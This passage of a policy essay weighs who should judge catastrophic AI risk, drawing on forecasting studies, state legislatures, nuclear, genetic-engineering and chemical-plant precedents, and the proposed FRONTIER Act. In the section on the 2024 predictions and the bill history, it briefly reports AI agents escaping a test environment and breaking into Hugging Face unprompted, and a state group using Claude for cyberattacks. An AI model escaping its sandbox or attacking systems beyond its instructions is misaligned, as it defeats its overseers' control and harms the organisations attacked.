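The best-known work in this field is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, published in 2005. Over almost 20 years he collected predictions on questions such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. The experts divided ten points among the possible outcomes (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*). *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that they were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models.

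The three studies tested people in very different conditions:

| | Friedman | Mandel and Barnes | Tetlock's 2005 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,894 officials | 15 analysts | 284 experts |
| Judgments | 63,130 | 1,514 | About 29,000 |
| Setting | Survey during a course | Reports that managers reviewed | Anonymous research study |
| Subject | Mostly current facts about world affairs | The analysts' own region, mostly less than a year ahead | Politics and economics, often five years or more ahead |
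| Result | Very overconfident | Accurate, somewhat underconfident | Overconfident |

Review probably explains part of the difference. The Canadian analysts had to defend each forecast to a manager and often consulted other experts, while Tetlock's experts had little to lose if they were wrong, because he had promised them anonymity. Mandel and Barnes think the prospect of facing skeptical readers made the analysts more careful. Feedback may help too, since people who never learn how often they were wrong have little reason to become less confident.

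The groups also answered different questions. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, point out that more than half of the Canadian forecasts were almost perfect, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. For example, it is usually safe to predict that two hostile countries will not go to war in the next six months. The later Canadian study found no evidence that easy topics were the main reason for the good results, but Tetlock and Mellers are right that nobody can fairly compare scores from different sets of questions.

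Results for American intelligence are mixed. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's analysis of 199 judgments on nuclear proliferation in National Intelligence Estimates. The judgments were quite overconfident at first but became more accurate over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found that 99 forecasts by American analysts were poorly calibrated overall. To score reports that gave no numbers, they had readers estimate the probabilities the reports implied. *Too soon to tell* objects that these estimates closely followed the readers' own opinions, so the scores may measure the readers' accuracy more than the reports'.

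People without classified information can also forecast foreign affairs well. From 2011 to 2013, the U.S. intelligence community sponsored a tournament in which five research teams forecast the answers to more than 200 questions. The Good Judgment Project, run by Tetlock and his colleagues, recruited thousands of members of the public and won. Each year it put its most accurate 2 percent, called superforecasters, into special teams, and they stayed accurate the next year. Tetlock and Mellers cite a newspaper columnist's report that the project's best methods beat the intelligence community's own forecasts. That claim is secondhand and comes from the winners, but it suggests that training, teamwork and good ways of combining forecasts can make up for a lack of classified information on some questions.

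These studies support trusting a federal AI assessment more if several people have checked it and the agency tracks how accurate its past assessments were. They give little reason to trust a single official who says he is 90 percent sure. The public does not know which kind of judgment led the Commerce Department to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

### Specialists who forecast AI

Experts on foreign affairs may be poor judges of AI, so tests of people who know biology or AI are more relevant. Most of the evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist.

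The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in 2025, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test about fixing failed laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

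The experts had said they would raise their estimate fivefold if a model reached a certain score on a written test, and one did so at least five years before most of them expected. But people can answer written questions about an experiment without being able to carry it out.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial designed to measure that gap. The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial with 153 novices, who had eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and using cells to produce adeno-associated virus, which is not known to cause disease. One group could use the internet. The other could also use several AI models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

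*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that 6.6 percent of the internet group completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2 percent of the group with AI. The difference was not statistically significant. The median forecast for the AI group, from 77 forecasters who made their predictions before the results were known, was 27 percent, about five times too high. Virologists were furthest off at 40 percent, while superforecasters said 16 percent. The groups of forecasters were small, so their ranking is uncertain. The virologists may have overestimated because people who have done a task for years forget how hard it is for a beginner.

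In these two studies, specialists underestimated how soon models would match virologists on a written test, but overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory. A policymaker therefore can't correct their advice just by assuming that they exaggerate risks, or that they understate them.

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. A tournament in 2022 asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate,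 and neither beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

More recent forecasts have had the same problem. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the best AI score on a very hard programming test to reach 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader replied that 33 percent meant solving five of 15 problems, so the jump was less dramatic than it sounds.

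The same panel's forecasts of more general ability are harder to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The definition required AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Forecasters are sometimes accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for a very difficult mathematics test was 40 percent, and the best model scored 40.7 percent. They missed most clearly on a hacking test, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Hacking is the ability that Executive Order 14409 covers, so officials who set a hacking threshold should expect models to reach it sooner than specialists predict.

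None of these scores shows whose estimates of catastrophic risk to trust. In the 2022 tournament, people who did well on short-term questions held no consistent view of the long-term risks. Catastrophes are also too rare to show quickly whose estimates are accurate. If the yearly risk of an engineered epidemic is 0.3 percent, the chance of 20 years without one is about 94 percent. If the yearly risk is 1.5 percent, the chance is still about 74 percent. Twenty years without an engineered epidemic would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower estimate over the higher one.

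### What researchers know about state legislators

Nobody seems to have scored a large number of forecasts by state legislators. The closest study on AI is a field experiment by the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff. With the think tank The Future Society, they emailed more than 7,000 state legislators about AI policy. Some legislators received expert information, others received a story about AI, and a control group received a plainer message. The researchers tracked whether the legislators followed links and signed up for a webinar.

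Stories got about as much response as expert information, and both got more than the plain message. The experiment measured interest, and someone who clicks on a story may go on to read the evidence carefully. Still, a frightening story can be atypical or wrong, which might worry people who want policy to follow the evidence. The experiment also had no comparison group of security officials, who might respond to stories in the same way.

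Surveys suggest that many elected officials know they lack expertise. Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local policymakers across the United States in 2022 and 2023, and many felt poorly informed and unprepared to make decisions about AI. These were local officials, who have less staff than most state legislators. Officials who feel unprepared may also judge better than confident ones if that leads them to ask for help.

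David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked state legislators and candidates what share of their constituents supported various policies, and compared the answers with opinion polls. Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, often by more than ten percentage points. The study didn't test judgments of risk, but politicians should know public opinion well, so it would be surprising if they judged unfamiliar technical risks much better.

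#### Time and staff

Researchers more often measure legislatures' resources than how accurately legislators judge risks. The political scientist Peverill Squire's index compares legislators' pay, days in session and staff with those of Congress, which scores 1. California usually ranks first among the states at around 0.6, and New Hampshire, which pays its legislators $100 a year, is close to zero. The National Conference of State Legislatures counts ten legislatures as full-time or nearly so, including those of California, New York and Illinois. Utah's regular session lasts 45 days a year, and Texas's lasts up to 140 days every two years.

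The legislatures of the three states with frontier AI laws have more time and staff than most. No study has tested whether better-staffed legislatures estimate risks more accurately, so this doesn't show that they judge AI well. Their attention is also limited. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener counted more than 50 AI bills in California's 2024 session, with about 30 still under consideration that August.

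A full-time legislature can at least find out what specialists think. The working group that Newsom convened after his veto published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025, three months before he signed SB 53. Twenty-four people reviewed the draft, including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist who warns of catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan, who is much more skeptical. Janet Napolitano, a former U.S. Secretary of Homeland Security, also reviewed it.

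The group took no position on particular bills and acknowledged that experts disagreed about how likely severe harms were. It called AI's scientific foundations immature and recommended policies that would produce better evidence, such as publishing safety practices and reporting harmful incidents, both of which SB 53 requires. This was a sensible way to handle uncertainty, because a legislature can decide to collect evidence without knowing whether a catastrophe has a 1 percent or a 10 percent chance.

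Congress also has limited capacity to assess technology. In 1995 it stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on scientific questions for more than 20 years. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has since taken on some of that work. No study shows that Congress's larger staff makes its members better judges of AI risks than state legislators.

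### Checking the 2024 predictions

The dispute over SB 1047 is a small test of both sides' judgment. In August 2024, Lofgren claimed that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, which was a fair description of the published research. Earlier that year, the research organization RAND had asked teams to plan biological attacks and found that plans made with AI were not significantly better than those made without it. In an OpenAI trial with 100 biology experts and students, GPT-4 made participants slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

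Wiener relied mainly on expert opinion and the developers' own warnings. In his reply to Lofgren, he quoted a specialist who had tested one AI tool intensively and said that such tools had gone "from absolute crap a year ago to being quite good". Wiener called the risks "very tangible", which was too strong for the evidence he had, but he was right that models were improving quickly.

Within a year, the developers had become more worried. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. In July, OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT Agent, though it said it had no definite evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

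Active Site's trial then supported Lofgren's caution, though less strongly than the headline result suggests. The percentages correspond to about five successes in the internet group and four in the AI group. Even if ten people in the AI group had succeeded, twice as many as in the internet group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected AI to raise the success rate from 12 to 27 percent. The trial is strong evidence against an effect that large, but it could have missed a modest one. It also tested only novices and models from mid-2025, and no repeat with newer models appears to be public. Parry and colleagues report that, after learning the result, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

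Wiener also cited the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected that advanced models would soon be able to create new pathogens. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that AI had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. These viruses are harmless to people, and the researchers had excluded viruses that infect humans from the training data. The result partly supports Esvelt's prediction, but it came from specialized models trained with far less than 10^26 operations. SB 53 would not cover them, and neither would SB 1047, which Wiener described as limited to models that cost more than $100 million to train. This case supports Newsom's warning about smaller, specialized models.

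The evidence for Wiener's concerns is strongest on hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations. The model did most of the work, and a small number of the attacks succeeded. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, though no one had told them to. Neither case came close to a catastrophe as California's law defines one, but the second showed that AI agents can escape a test and attack a real company.

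Lofgren was right that the evidence was thin and that testers lacked reliable standards, and there has still been no mass-casualty event. Wiener was also right that dangerous abilities were developing faster than the evidence about them.

Lofgren has been less accurate about Congress. She said in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance". President Trump revoked Biden's AI order less than four months later. Wiener doubted that Congress would act, and so far he has been right.

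Neither Lofgren nor Wiener stated a probability, so neither can be given a Brier score. Suppose Lofgren had given a 10 percent chance, and Wiener 60 percent, that AI agents would break into a real company without being told to by the end of 2026. Lofgren would have scored 0.81 and Wiener 0.16. If they had given the same odds on an AI catastrophe killing more than 50 people by then, and none occurred, Lofgren would have scored 0.01 and Wiener 0.36.

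## Who judged the danger with nuclear power, genetic engineering and chemical plants?

Forecasting scores can't yet show who best judges the risk of AI catastrophe, but Americans have had to choose who would judge the dangers of other technologies. Congress put a federal commission in charge of nuclear reactor safety. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a board that included a nun, a structural engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business to review genetic engineering. For chemical plants, Congress set up a federal security program and let New Jersey set stricter rules.

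Each case resembles frontier AI in some ways and not in others:

| | Nuclear reactors | Genetic engineering, 1976 | Chemical plant security | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maturity of the science | High for radiation doses, lower for the odds of an accident | Low | High | Low |
| Federal regulator with binding powers | Yes | Only over research it funded | From 2007 to 2023 | None for model safety |
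| Secret evidence | Weapons designs and plant security | Almost none | Threat intelligence and plants' security plans | Some government tests and intelligence, and developers' own records |
| Where the harm could fall | Mostly near the plant, but a bad accident could spread far | The laboratory first, then possibly anywhere | Within some miles of the plant | Anywhere |

### Minnesota's stricter limits

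In May 1969, Minnesota's pollution agency gave the Northern States Power Company a permit for a reactor at Monticello, on the Mississippi River. The permit set much stricter limits on radioactive releases than those of the federal regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The company sued and won, although it could have met both sets of limits and no federal statute expressly reserved the subject for the AEC. In the Eighth Circuit's *Northern States Power Company v. the State of Minnesota* (1971), two of the three judges held that Congress had left the states no authority over radiation from reactors.

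The judges relied mostly on a 1959 amendment, which let the AEC transfer some of its powers to states by agreement, but not its power over reactors. They reasoned that Congress would hardly have needed such agreements if states already had the power. The congressional committee behind the amendment had explained that radioactive materials of the kind hospitals use posed a "local and limited" hazard, while reactors were more dangerous and would stay with the AEC.

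The judges also worried that a state might be "so overprotective" that it stifled nuclear power. They thought Congress wanted the AEC to balance industrial progress and safety. The AEC therefore decided both how large the risk was and how much of it Minnesotans should accept. People who want security experts to decide on frontier models are asking for those experts to have both powers, but Congress had given the AEC those powers by statute.

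The dissenting judge, Martin Van Oosterhout, replied that Congress knew how to exclude the states in plain words and had not done so. He had good evidence from a 1959 hearing, where a lawyer for the committee asked whether the bill should say if states could license reactors, and gave Minnesota as his example. The AEC's lawyer preferred to leave such details to the courts. The states and the industry then waited twelve years for an answer, which the Supreme Court affirmed a year later without writing an opinion.

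Minnesota lost its power to set limits but got much of the protection it wanted. In June 1971, while the appeal was pending, the AEC proposed far tighter guidelines for releases from reactors. Other critics had also pressed the AEC, so Minnesota was only partly responsible for the proposal.

The AEC also had a conflict of interest, because Congress had told it to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Despite its expertise, the AEC lost the public's trust, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

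### What the states kept

California stopped new reactors without regulating their safety. A 1976 law barred new plants until the federal government had approved a proven method of permanently disposing of their waste. Two utilities sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development* (1983). Justice Byron White wrote that a ban based on safety would be void, because the federal government had taken over all regulation of nuclear safety. But states had always decided whether they needed a power plant and whether it was worth the money.

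California said its concern was economic. Without a disposal site, spent fuel might fill the storage pools and force reactors to shut down, which would make them a bad investment. The utilities suspected that the state was really worried about radiation. White declined to investigate the state's motive, partly because legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons.

California has no authority over reactor safety, but its ban has kept utilities from starting new reactors there since 1976. According to The Spokesman-Review's *5 states strike nuclear deals with feds*, the country now has more than 95,000 metric tons of spent fuel and other radioactive waste, and plans for a permanent site in Nevada have long been stalled.

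Vermont was less careful when it passed laws that would have let it close an existing reactor. A federal appeals court struck them down in 2013 after finding that legislators had been thinking about radiation safety. So a state's stated purpose can still matter, at least when the record contradicts it.

If Congress reserved catastrophic AI risk for the federal government, states could try the same approach. They might regulate frontier developers to protect consumers, or limit data centers to protect the electricity supply. Courts would have to decide which of these laws had a real local purpose and which were really safety laws, so a federal takeover would probably produce years of lawsuits.

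Juries could also still judge nuclear companies under state law. In November 1974, plutonium from a Kerr-McGee fuel plant in Oklahoma contaminated Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst at the plant, and her apartment. She died in an unrelated car crash a few days later, and her father sued. The federal investigation found only one violation by the company in the incident, failing to record the dates of two urine samples. The jury still awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. It had also heard that the plant's unaccounted-for plutonium slightly exceeded the federal limit.

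An appeals court threw out the punitive damages and, for a separate reason, most of the compensation. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court revived the punitive award by five votes to four, but left the company free to challenge the amount. The majority admitted the "tension" in letting a jury punish a company over safety when the state could not set safety rules, but Congress had accepted that tension. When Congress capped the industry's liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million in 1957, it assumed that victims would sue under state law, and it had given them no federal remedy.

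Justice Harry Blackmun found this absurd. He wrote in dissent that Congress had excluded the states because they lacked technical expertise, yet the Court was now letting a jury punish a company for falling short of the jury's own idea of safety. He had a point about competence, but the jury, unlike the regulator, did not have to write rules for an industry and only heard evidence about one contamination after it had happened.

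California's public nuisance suit against OpenAI is similar because it does not depend on an AI safety statute. If Congress took over AI safety regulation without mentioning such claims, *Silkwood* would help the state argue that they survive. Congress could avoid that argument by specifying whether they do.

### How a state earns federal powers

The 1959 amendment also created a way for states to regulate less dangerous radioactive materials. According to the NRC's *Agreement State Program*, a governor and the NRC's chairman can sign an agreement that gives the state authority over radioisotopes, uranium, thorium and small quantities of the materials that can fuel a bomb, but not over reactors.

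The state has to show that it is ready. The NRC's *Agreement States* describes how the process works:

1. The governor sends the NRC a letter saying that the state plans to seek an agreement.
2. The state submits its laws, regulations, procedures, staff qualifications and a draft agreement.
3. NRC staff check whether the program would protect the public adequately and whether it is compatible with the federal one.
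4. The governor certifies the application and makes a formal request, and the NRC assesses it.

The checks continue after the handover. According to the NRC's *National Materials Program*, teams that include federal and state staff review each program periodically.

Indiana became the 41st Agreement State on September 24, 2026. WBAA's *Indiana will oversee some radioactive materials under new federal agreement* (2026) reports that the state took over 213 licenses, held by hospitals, universities, manufacturers and others. The NRC now handles only about a tenth of the country's more than 18,000 licenses for radioactive materials. In 1959, states had little experience in this field, and the committee hoped the program would encourage them to "increase their knowledge and capacities", which it clearly did, though not evenly. Sarah Sanderlin, who chairs the Agreement States' organization, told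 the NRC that the states' main problems are a lack of staff, training, specialists and resources.

The program offers a more useful test of competence than anything in the dispute over frontier AI. In Indiana's case, the NRC examines the agency that will do the work and the rules it will apply, not whether the state's legislators understand radiation. A federal AI regulator could likewise check whether New York's new office has staff who can read an AI agent's logs and, if it does, let the office investigate incidents under federal law. Testing whether AI models can help someone build nuclear weapons would remain a federal job.

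This arrangement gives states substantial work but leaves most of the policy to the federal government. Using it for AI would raise two serious difficulties. First, the NRC can hand over powers because Congress gave them to it, while CAISI has no powers over developers to hand over. Second, the compatibility requirement can force a state to weaken its protections. The NRC has proposed dropping a 50-year-old principle that companies should keep radiation exposure as low as they reasonably can, even when it is already below the legal limit. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told WBAA that Indiana would not be able to protect workers more strictly than the new federal rules do.

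### How well nuclear power fits

Nuclear power is the best precedent for supporters of federal control over frontier AI. In 1959 the AEC told Congress that the more hazardous materials raised such complex safety questions that it was "not likely that any State would be prepared to deal with them". The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Silkwood* that Congress excluded the states from regulating nuclear safety because it believed this. Frontier models also belong with reactors under the committee's test of whether a hazard is local and limited, since they are even less confined to one place than a reactor is.

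Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a history of how Congress has handled new technologies. They consider the development of general-purpose models the strongest case for federal AI rules, because the market is national and federal agencies can attract scarce specialists more easily than states can. They cite the NRC as an example of what a well-staffed federal body can do. It keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear site, which few states could match.

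The best objection to using nuclear power as a precedent for removing state AI laws is that federal regulation of nuclear power came first. The federal government had controlled nuclear technology since the 1940s and licensed private reactors since 1954, so an experienced regulator with legal powers already existed when courts ruled that Minnesota could not impose its own rules. Frontier AI has only a small testing center and a voluntary scheme. Fu and Phillips-Robins show that Congress has usually set a federal rule when it displaced state rules. The nuclear example supports building a similar regulator for AI, but it is a poor argument for removing state laws before that regulator exists.

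The judges in the nuclear cases discussed Congress's intentions, technical skill and the need for uniform rules. Minnesota's officials could read the AEC's limits on radioactive releases in published regulations. Because the cases did not depend on classified evidence, they are not a precedent for Lehane's argument from classified access.

Some people in the AI industry might also come to regret the comparison, because a single national regulator can be slower than several state ones. Fu and Phillips-Robins warn that it can become a bottleneck for new inventions, and critics have long blamed the NRC for holding up reactors.

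### A city reviews genetic engineering

Recombinant DNA research joins pieces of DNA from different organisms, often by putting a gene into bacteria that then copy it. In the mid-1970s, some biologists feared that the altered bacteria might escape and make people ill. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, published safety guidelines that ranked laboratories from P1 to P4, the most tightly sealed. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, and Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings.

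The city council then voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories, according to *Current Opinion* in Science for the People, a magazine critical of the research. The council also set up an Experimentation Review Board, which had no research scientists, though several members worked in public health. It later extended the moratorium while the board finished its work.

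The board spent about a hundred hours on the subject over several months. Its members visited laboratories and heard from scientists for and against the research. They also staged a mock trial, in which the two sides questioned each other while the board listened as a jury would. A layperson can't easily tell which of two biologists is right about a bacterium's chances of surviving in the human gut, but it helps to hear each of them answer the other's best question.

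In January 1977 the board recommended letting P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra precautions. The council made the recommendations law the next month. According to the National Library of Medicine, Cambridge went beyond the NIH by requiring safety training for laboratory workers and seats for technicians on the committees that oversaw the research. The city also set up a permanent biohazards committee. Dahl (1977) reports in *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* that three former board members soon advised the committee to review the research broadly.

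Scientists on both sides respected the result. George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, said the board had "exercised sober judgement", The Harvard Crimson reported. Matthew Meselson, who headed Harvard's biochemistry department and disagreed with Wald, was also impressed. Wald's praise is good evidence that the board was fair, because it had rejected his position.

Over the next few years, biologists found that the weakened bacteria survived poorly outside the laboratory, and many concluded that they had exaggerated the danger. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1979. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the research and passed none of them. Cambridge's rules did not drive scientists away, and the city became one of the world's largest centers of biotechnology.

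#### What the board had that AI legislators lack

Genetic engineering in 1976 was legally closer to AI today than nuclear power was. The science was young, Congress had passed no law, and the federal guidelines bound only researchers who took NIH money. Cambridge made the guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city. California did something similar with the leading developers' safety frameworks in SB 53. In both cases, politicians borrowed most of the technical content from experts and added supervision. This takes less expertise than writing safety rules from scratch, and Cambridge's experience suggests that lay people can do it well.

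It is harder to say whether the board judged the danger correctly, and it deserves more credit for its method than for the result. The research turned out to be fairly safe, so any board that allowed it would look wise afterward, even one that had chosen at random. If the fears had been justified, the same recommendation might have looked reckless.

Its members also had almost all the relevant evidence, because biologists published their experiments. A similar board for a frontier model would depend on the developer for much of its evidence and could do little about nuclear weapons risks.

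Cambridge could keep a risky experiment out of its own laboratories but not out of another city's, and an escaped microbe could have spread across city limits. The council's restrictions also applied only in Cambridge, but a pause California imposed on a frontier model might in effect cover the whole country.

### Chemical plants and a federal program that lapsed

A terrorist who blew up a tank of chlorine could poison a neighborhood. New Jersey, which has many chemical plants close to homes, acted early. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the state passed the Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act, which requires plants with especially dangerous substances to plan against accidents. Hundreds of the state's water and sewage works later stopped keeping large stocks of chlorine gas. In 2005 the state ordered chemical plants to improve their security, and the most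 dangerous ones to consider whether they could use safer chemicals or processes.

The federal program, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, began in 2007 under the Department of Homeland Security. Companies had to tell the department if they held certain chemicals above set amounts. The department identified the high-risk plants, which had to write security plans and submit to inspections. It could reject an inadequate plan but could not require any particular security measure, so New Jersey's requirement to consider safer chemicals went further.

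At first the department suggested that its rules might override stricter state ones. New Jersey's members of Congress objected, and in December 2007 Congress let states go further unless their law actually conflicted with the federal one, which made the program what AI policy debates call a federal floor.

The federal specialists started slowly and had not approved a single security plan by late 2011. In 2013 a fertilizer depot in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. The company had reported its large stock of ammonium nitrate to a Texas agency but never to the federal program, so the federal officials, who had intelligence on terrorists that Texas lacked, did not know about the site. The program later improved a good deal and eventually covered about 3,200 high-risk plants.

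The federal security program for chemical plants ended because it needed repeated renewal by Congress, and the last renewal failed. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the program's legal authority expired on July 28. Federal officials could no longer require inspections or make plants check workers' names against the terrorist watch list. Two years later Congress had still not revived the program. New Jersey's own requirements stayed in force throughout. In states that had relied on the federal program, plants could choose whether to keep following their security plans.

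In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study of how to protect AI developers against theft and sabotage, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) look for lessons in several sectors, including the chemical industry. They find that security programs work less well when they lack capable leadership, clear requirements, ways to check compliance or means of enforcement. Of the approaches they compare for AI, they expect mandatory federal standards to give the most security and to cost companies the most. The chemical program had that kind of legal force, but it ended even though neither the House nor most senators had voted to end it.

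For frontier AI, this is an argument for leaving state laws in place even after Congress acts. A federal AI statute might expire, or a later administration might stop enforcing it. If Congress had overridden the state laws, the country could end up with neither. State and federal laws could operate together even if some information had to stay secret. The chemical program restricted access to plants' security plans, but state officials who needed the information could see it after some training, without a full security clearance.

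The comparison between chemical plants and frontier AI is weakest on geography. A chemical plant in New Jersey stays there, its neighbors bear most of the danger, and the state's stricter rules place no burden on a plant in Louisiana. These conditions are close to those in Oates's theory of local choice, but frontier AI does not meet them. Congress might still want state laws on AI as a backup, but it would have more reason than it had with chemical plants to limit how far each state could go beyond the federal minimum.

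## How would the bills before Congress divide the work?

Congress started in 2025 with proposals to block state AI laws without replacing them. By December 2026 its leading frontier AI bill contained a long list of federal duties, and one of the bill's two main authors wanted stricter state laws to remain in force alongside them. Neither chamber has passed any version.

### From a moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

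In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on most state AI laws. In the Senate, Ted Cruz made the ban a condition of broadband funding, then agreed with Marsha Blackburn to shorten it to five years. She soon abandoned that compromise and moved to strike the whole provision, which the Senate did on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1.

Supporters tried again in the autumn. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, and President Trump publicly backed the idea. Scalise gave up in early December for lack of support. The following week, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws.

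In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its legislative framework for AI. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), its goals were to protect children, keep electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. The list does not include catastrophic risk, so states with frontier AI laws had little reason to see the framework as a replacement for those laws.

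Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first detailed proposal on June 4. Their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft, would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Cato Institute's summary says it also contained transparency duties and sections on research, job training, cybersecurity and international cooperation.

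In a letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states objected to the freeze, warning that "the tech industry will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). A company sued over a harmful chatbot, for example, could argue that the state was really regulating how the company had trained the model. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but that its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing as written.

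Obernolte and Trahan then revised the frontier AI part and introduced it with four colleagues on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes one of the four, Erin Houchin, pointing out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

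The July bill replaced the freeze with a narrower ban on state laws that has no end date. In December, Doug Fiefia objected to a three-year clause, in what Keith reports as a criticism of the "Frontier AI Act". His objection therefore fits the June draft better than the July bill.

### Three sizes of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts from the same threshold as the states, 10^26 operations. It then sorts developers by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous 36 months:

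| | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a published safety framework, a yearly outside audit, yearly registration, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuing review by a federally licensed private organization |

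The states judge a developer's size only by revenue, so they would sometimes disagree with the federal government about which developers are large. A laboratory that has a frontier model, $30 million in yearly revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over three years would be a large developer under the federal bill but not in California, New York or Illinois, where the line is $500 million in yearly revenue. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue but only $900 million in AI spending over three years would need a safety framework under the three states' laws but not under the federal bill.

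A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules. This official could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If more efficient training methods produced dangerous models below 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

The bill goes further than state laws on incidents by requiring developers to report loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, even if nobody is hurt. A developer would have 72 hours to report after learning enough to reasonably believe that it had lost control of a model. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, though the bill does not define "loss of control".

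### Private reviewers and an emergency brake

The yearly audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, with nearly the same rules on the auditor's independence and access to documents. An auditor would check whether a company had followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

For very large developers, a licensed "independent verification organization" would also judge whether the framework was good enough. It would report at least every six months, and the developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems. Under the bill's test, the reviewers would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. In the earlier example about releasing a model, this is the question of whether *B* is greater than *pL*.

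Two organizations could agree on every fact about a model and still reach different answers, like the two officials in that example. The Under Secretary could narrow such differences by setting minimum requirements for assessments, but the bill gives no guidance on how to weigh lives against benefits.

Developers would choose their own reviewers and might look for lenient ones. The Under Secretary could revoke a reviewer's license if models it had approved turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. But the bill would let victims of a catastrophe sue a licensed reviewer only over death or serious injury, and they would have to prove willful misconduct.

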